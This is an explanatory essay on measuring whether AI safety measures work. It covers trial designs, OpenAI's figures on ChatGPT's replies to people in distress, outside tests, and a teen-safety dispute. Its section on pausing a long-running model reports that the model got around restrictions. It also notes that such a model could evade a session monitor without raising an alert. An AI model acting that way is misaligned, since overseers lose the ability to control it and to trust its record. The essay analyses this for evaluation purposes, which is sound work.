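Sometimes the provider has to give a safeguard to everyone above a certain risk score. It can then compare accounts just above the cut-off with accounts just below it, which are probably similar otherwise. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. The trial guidelines list it, along with difference-in-differences and instrumental variables, as a fallback when a randomized trial is not feasible. This comparison identifies the effect only for accounts near the cut-off, so the effect on the riskiest accounts remains unknown.

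Simulated conversations put no users at risk, and a provider can run thousands of them with and without a safeguard. They show how the model replies, but not what a real person would have done next.

If the provider does randomize, the guidelines call for ethics review, informed consent and preset thresholds for pausing the study. The provider could also cap the number of extra harms in one group. Consent is difficult in a study of misuse because attackers who know their assigned policy can plan around it. The guidelines allow deception if an ethics board approves it and researchers tell participants the truth afterwards.

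### What the AI trial guidelines require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers, in its glossary, to fix the estimand before they collect data and to identify the population, treatment, comparator, outcome and any variables that the analysis conditions on. None of the 33 guidelines is about estimands as such, and the glossary entry refers readers to a guideline on p-values. But other guidelines settle parts of the estimand. They recommend that researchers choose one primary outcome, or one combined measure, before the trial, estimate the effect of assignment in their main analysis, and also estimate the effect among compliers (the LATE from the draft-lottery example) as a check.

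The guidelines also include a template for reporting results. For the chatbot, with invented figures, the report might read, "Among owners whose signal first turned high between March and May, assignment to the full programme, compared with assignment to filter and review, lowered confirmed serious harms by 14 per 1,000 (95% interval 8 to 20) over twelve weeks." Applying the result to other people or models would require more evidence.

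Neither the definition nor the template has a separate place for what happens after the first decision. This matters little in a trial that gives people an AI tool once, but in a safety programme, researchers have to include the later steps in the description of the treatment. The guidelines also cover only randomized trials with human outcomes, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

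### ChatGPT and people in distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), undesired responses fell by 65% to 80%. An undesired response is one that does not fully comply with the company's own rules for such conversations. The headline figures come from live traffic, but OpenAI also reported automated tests and ratings by clinicians:

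| Evidence | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | GPT-5 from 15 August | −65% | −65% | −80% |
| Automated tests | GPT-5 from before the update | −89% | −61% | −94% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o, an older model | −39% | −52% | −42% |

In the automated tests for psychosis and mania, the pass rate rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians found smaller improvements, even though they compared the new model with an older model than the tests did. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

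The automated tests have the clearest counterfactual, which is how the previous model would have replied to the same conversations. But OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), which can favour a new model. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but their failures are unrelated. In a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one only 10% of the time, although neither is better overall. On two self-harm tests in the addendum, failures fell by a little less than half. OpenAI warns that none of these error rates represent ordinary traffic.

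The live figures come closer to what users experienced. They imply a comparison with the responses people would have received in October if OpenAI had kept the August model and nothing else had changed. But other things did change. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to OpenAI's reasoning models. Willison (2025) quotes a late-September statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that OpenAI had started testing this routing on individual messages.

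Routing could affect the figures a lot. Suppose the default model receives 100 sensitive messages and fails on half of the 20 difficult ones and 5% of the 80 easier ones, or 14% overall. If another model takes over the difficult messages, the default model's failure rate falls to 5%, a 64% reduction, even though the default model has not improved. OpenAI does not say how it counted routed messages. For self-harm, it credits the reduction to the new model and additional safeguards together, so the figure measures their combined effect.

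Detection is also difficult. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all of these messages but also flagged 0.1% of the others would produce about ten false alarms for each real case. Small changes in the detector could therefore change the results considerably. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that later measurements may not be comparable.

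The report doesn't show what the new model achieved without the other measures, whether more people with harmless questions received needless crisis messages, or whether fewer users came to harm. OpenAI could answer the first two questions by randomizing which users get its next update first during a rollout of a week or two. If it also randomized routing, it would have four groups and could separate the effects of the model and the routing. Graders who didn't know which group a conversation came from would rate both distressed and ordinary conversations. If routing already protects people in crisis, it should stay on for everyone, and the study could then show only what the model adds to it.

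Measuring harm to people requires data about them. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a US medical centre. They found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, and doctors documented 24 of these after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers make no causal claim, and they warn that their search method could bias the results. Doctors probably ask about chatbots more often now that they know of the problem, which would raise the count by itself. The centre also had too few cases, 28 in more than three years, to tell whether an update had helped. A better study would follow users who agree to link their chat logs to their health records.

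### Later figures and outside tests

OpenAI has since reported further improvements. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but gives no starting rate. A rise from 60% to 90% would remove three quarters of the failures, while a rise from 20% to 30% would remove an eighth. This time the company checked for side effects and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in ordinary chats. More recently, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relayed OpenAI's figures for extended simulated conversations about self-harm. Newer models followed the company's policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

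These are still mainly results from the company's own difficult test cases. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says that such tests measure performance close to the worst case, while live measurements can pick up changes in how people use the model. Its newer public test has the same limitation. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes that the test's 1,215 synthetic conversations don't reflect how often each topic comes up in ChatGPT, and that one of OpenAI's own models does the grading.

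Outside tests have had mixed results. Two studies mentioned by Digital Trends found that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o and that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions. Soon after the October update, British psychologists found that the free version of ChatGPT still sometimes gave dangerous advice, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025). *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports harmful responses to self-harm prompts in 12% of cases for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. The team was testing its own product, so these figures need independent confirmation, but they aren't evidence of steady progress.

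The choice of outcome explains some of the disagreement. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at detecting crises in mental health conversations (8.95 against 8.03 out of 10) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.79). Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, nearly always in the first reply, so a test of first replies would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. The researchers then had the simulated user refuse help up to ten times. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner, and in OpenAI's two pairs it stopped after about half as many refusals. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody knows how persistent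 a chatbot should be, so this isn't necessarily a decline in safety.

A dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, shows how two counterfactuals can seem to contradict each other. The child-safety organisation Common Sense Media tested the service before and after the launch. Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, reports that on 201 prompts that called for crisis resources, the share of responses naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. If we treat the responses as independent, the 95% interval for this fall is about 1 to 19 percentage points. OpenAI replied that, in its own data, users under 18 received more hotline resources during the same period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*.

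Both claims could be true. If 1,000 conversations warranted a hotline message before the launch and 2,000 did afterwards, the number of hotline messages would rise from 330 to 460 even though the share of those conversations that received one fell. The fixed prompts are better evidence of whether the replies improved, provided the prompts resemble what teenagers write.

OpenAI also objected to the timing of the tests, saying that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active, according to L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Raj adds that parents' and teenagers' accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that Common Sense Media tested accounts linked for both shorter and longer periods. A protocol would have settled when follow-up starts and which version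 of the service counts, so both sides could have argued about the results.

### Pausing a long-running model

The second case concerns a model that OpenAI built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused internal access after the model got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not covered. They built new tests from these failures, trained the model further, gave users more control and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. Then they restored limited access.

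OpenAI offers two comparisons as evidence. Staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access.

The replays test what would have happened in those past situations if the safeguards had been in place. This is a sensible first step, but OpenAI chose situations that had gone wrong, and it notes that the model may not repeat the same action. A replay may therefore go well because the safeguards worked or because the model happened to behave differently. OpenAI gives no numbers and does not say whether it also replayed the situations without the safeguards. Running each situation many times in a sealed copy, with the original and retrained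 models and with the monitor on and off, would separate these explanations.

The weeks with no recorded failures are harder to interpret without knowing how much people used the model. If staff ran 1,000 sessions without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The result also depends on noticing failures, and a model that got around the monitor might leave no alert.

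Neither comparison shows whether retraining alone would have been enough, whether adding the monitor without a pause would have been just as safe, or what would happen with wider access. A pause may have been the right decision anyway, since staff had to act before they could know. OpenAI could now run the monitor in every session but let it interrupt for minor problems in only a random half of them. Because the same monitor would record problems in both groups, the company would learn how many problems the interruptions prevent and how much useful work they delay. Serious alerts should pause the session in both groups.

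### A protocol on one page

People who run safety measures on a live system often have more time for this work than they may think, even though attackers don't wait twelve weeks and a new model may replace the old one before a study ends. OpenAI announced its plans for sensitive conversations a month before the October update, which was long enough to write down a comparison.

Most of the protocol can also stay the same from one change to the next. The provider can define its outcomes, train its graders and set up random assignment once. For each new change, staff then need only fill in a page:

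- **Change:** on Monday at 9 am, lower the filter's cut-off from 0.80 to 0.75.
- **Alternative:** keep it at 0.80, with the same rules for review and suspension.
- **Accounts:** everyone active in the past week. A random half gets the change on Monday and the rest two weeks later.
- **Outcomes:** confirmed misuse and wrongly blocked requests per 1,000 owners over those two weeks.
- **Other changes:** a model update on Thursday, for both halves.
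- **Decision:** cancel the second half of the rollout if wrongly blocked requests rise by more than 10%.

Two weeks are usually too short to detect a change in rare harms, and staff should note this on the page. The provider can later combine results from several similar changes because it measured them all in the same way. If staff have to revise the page after the evaluation starts, they should record when and why, and report the results under both versions.

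In an emergency, the provider should protect everyone immediately. Staff can still save the settings and risk signals from just before the change, and write the specification page that day without looking at the outcomes. Once the danger has passed, the provider may be able to randomize by lifting the emergency filter for a random half of accounts a week or two before the rest. This would show whether the provider still needs the filter, but not how much harm the filter prevented during the attack.
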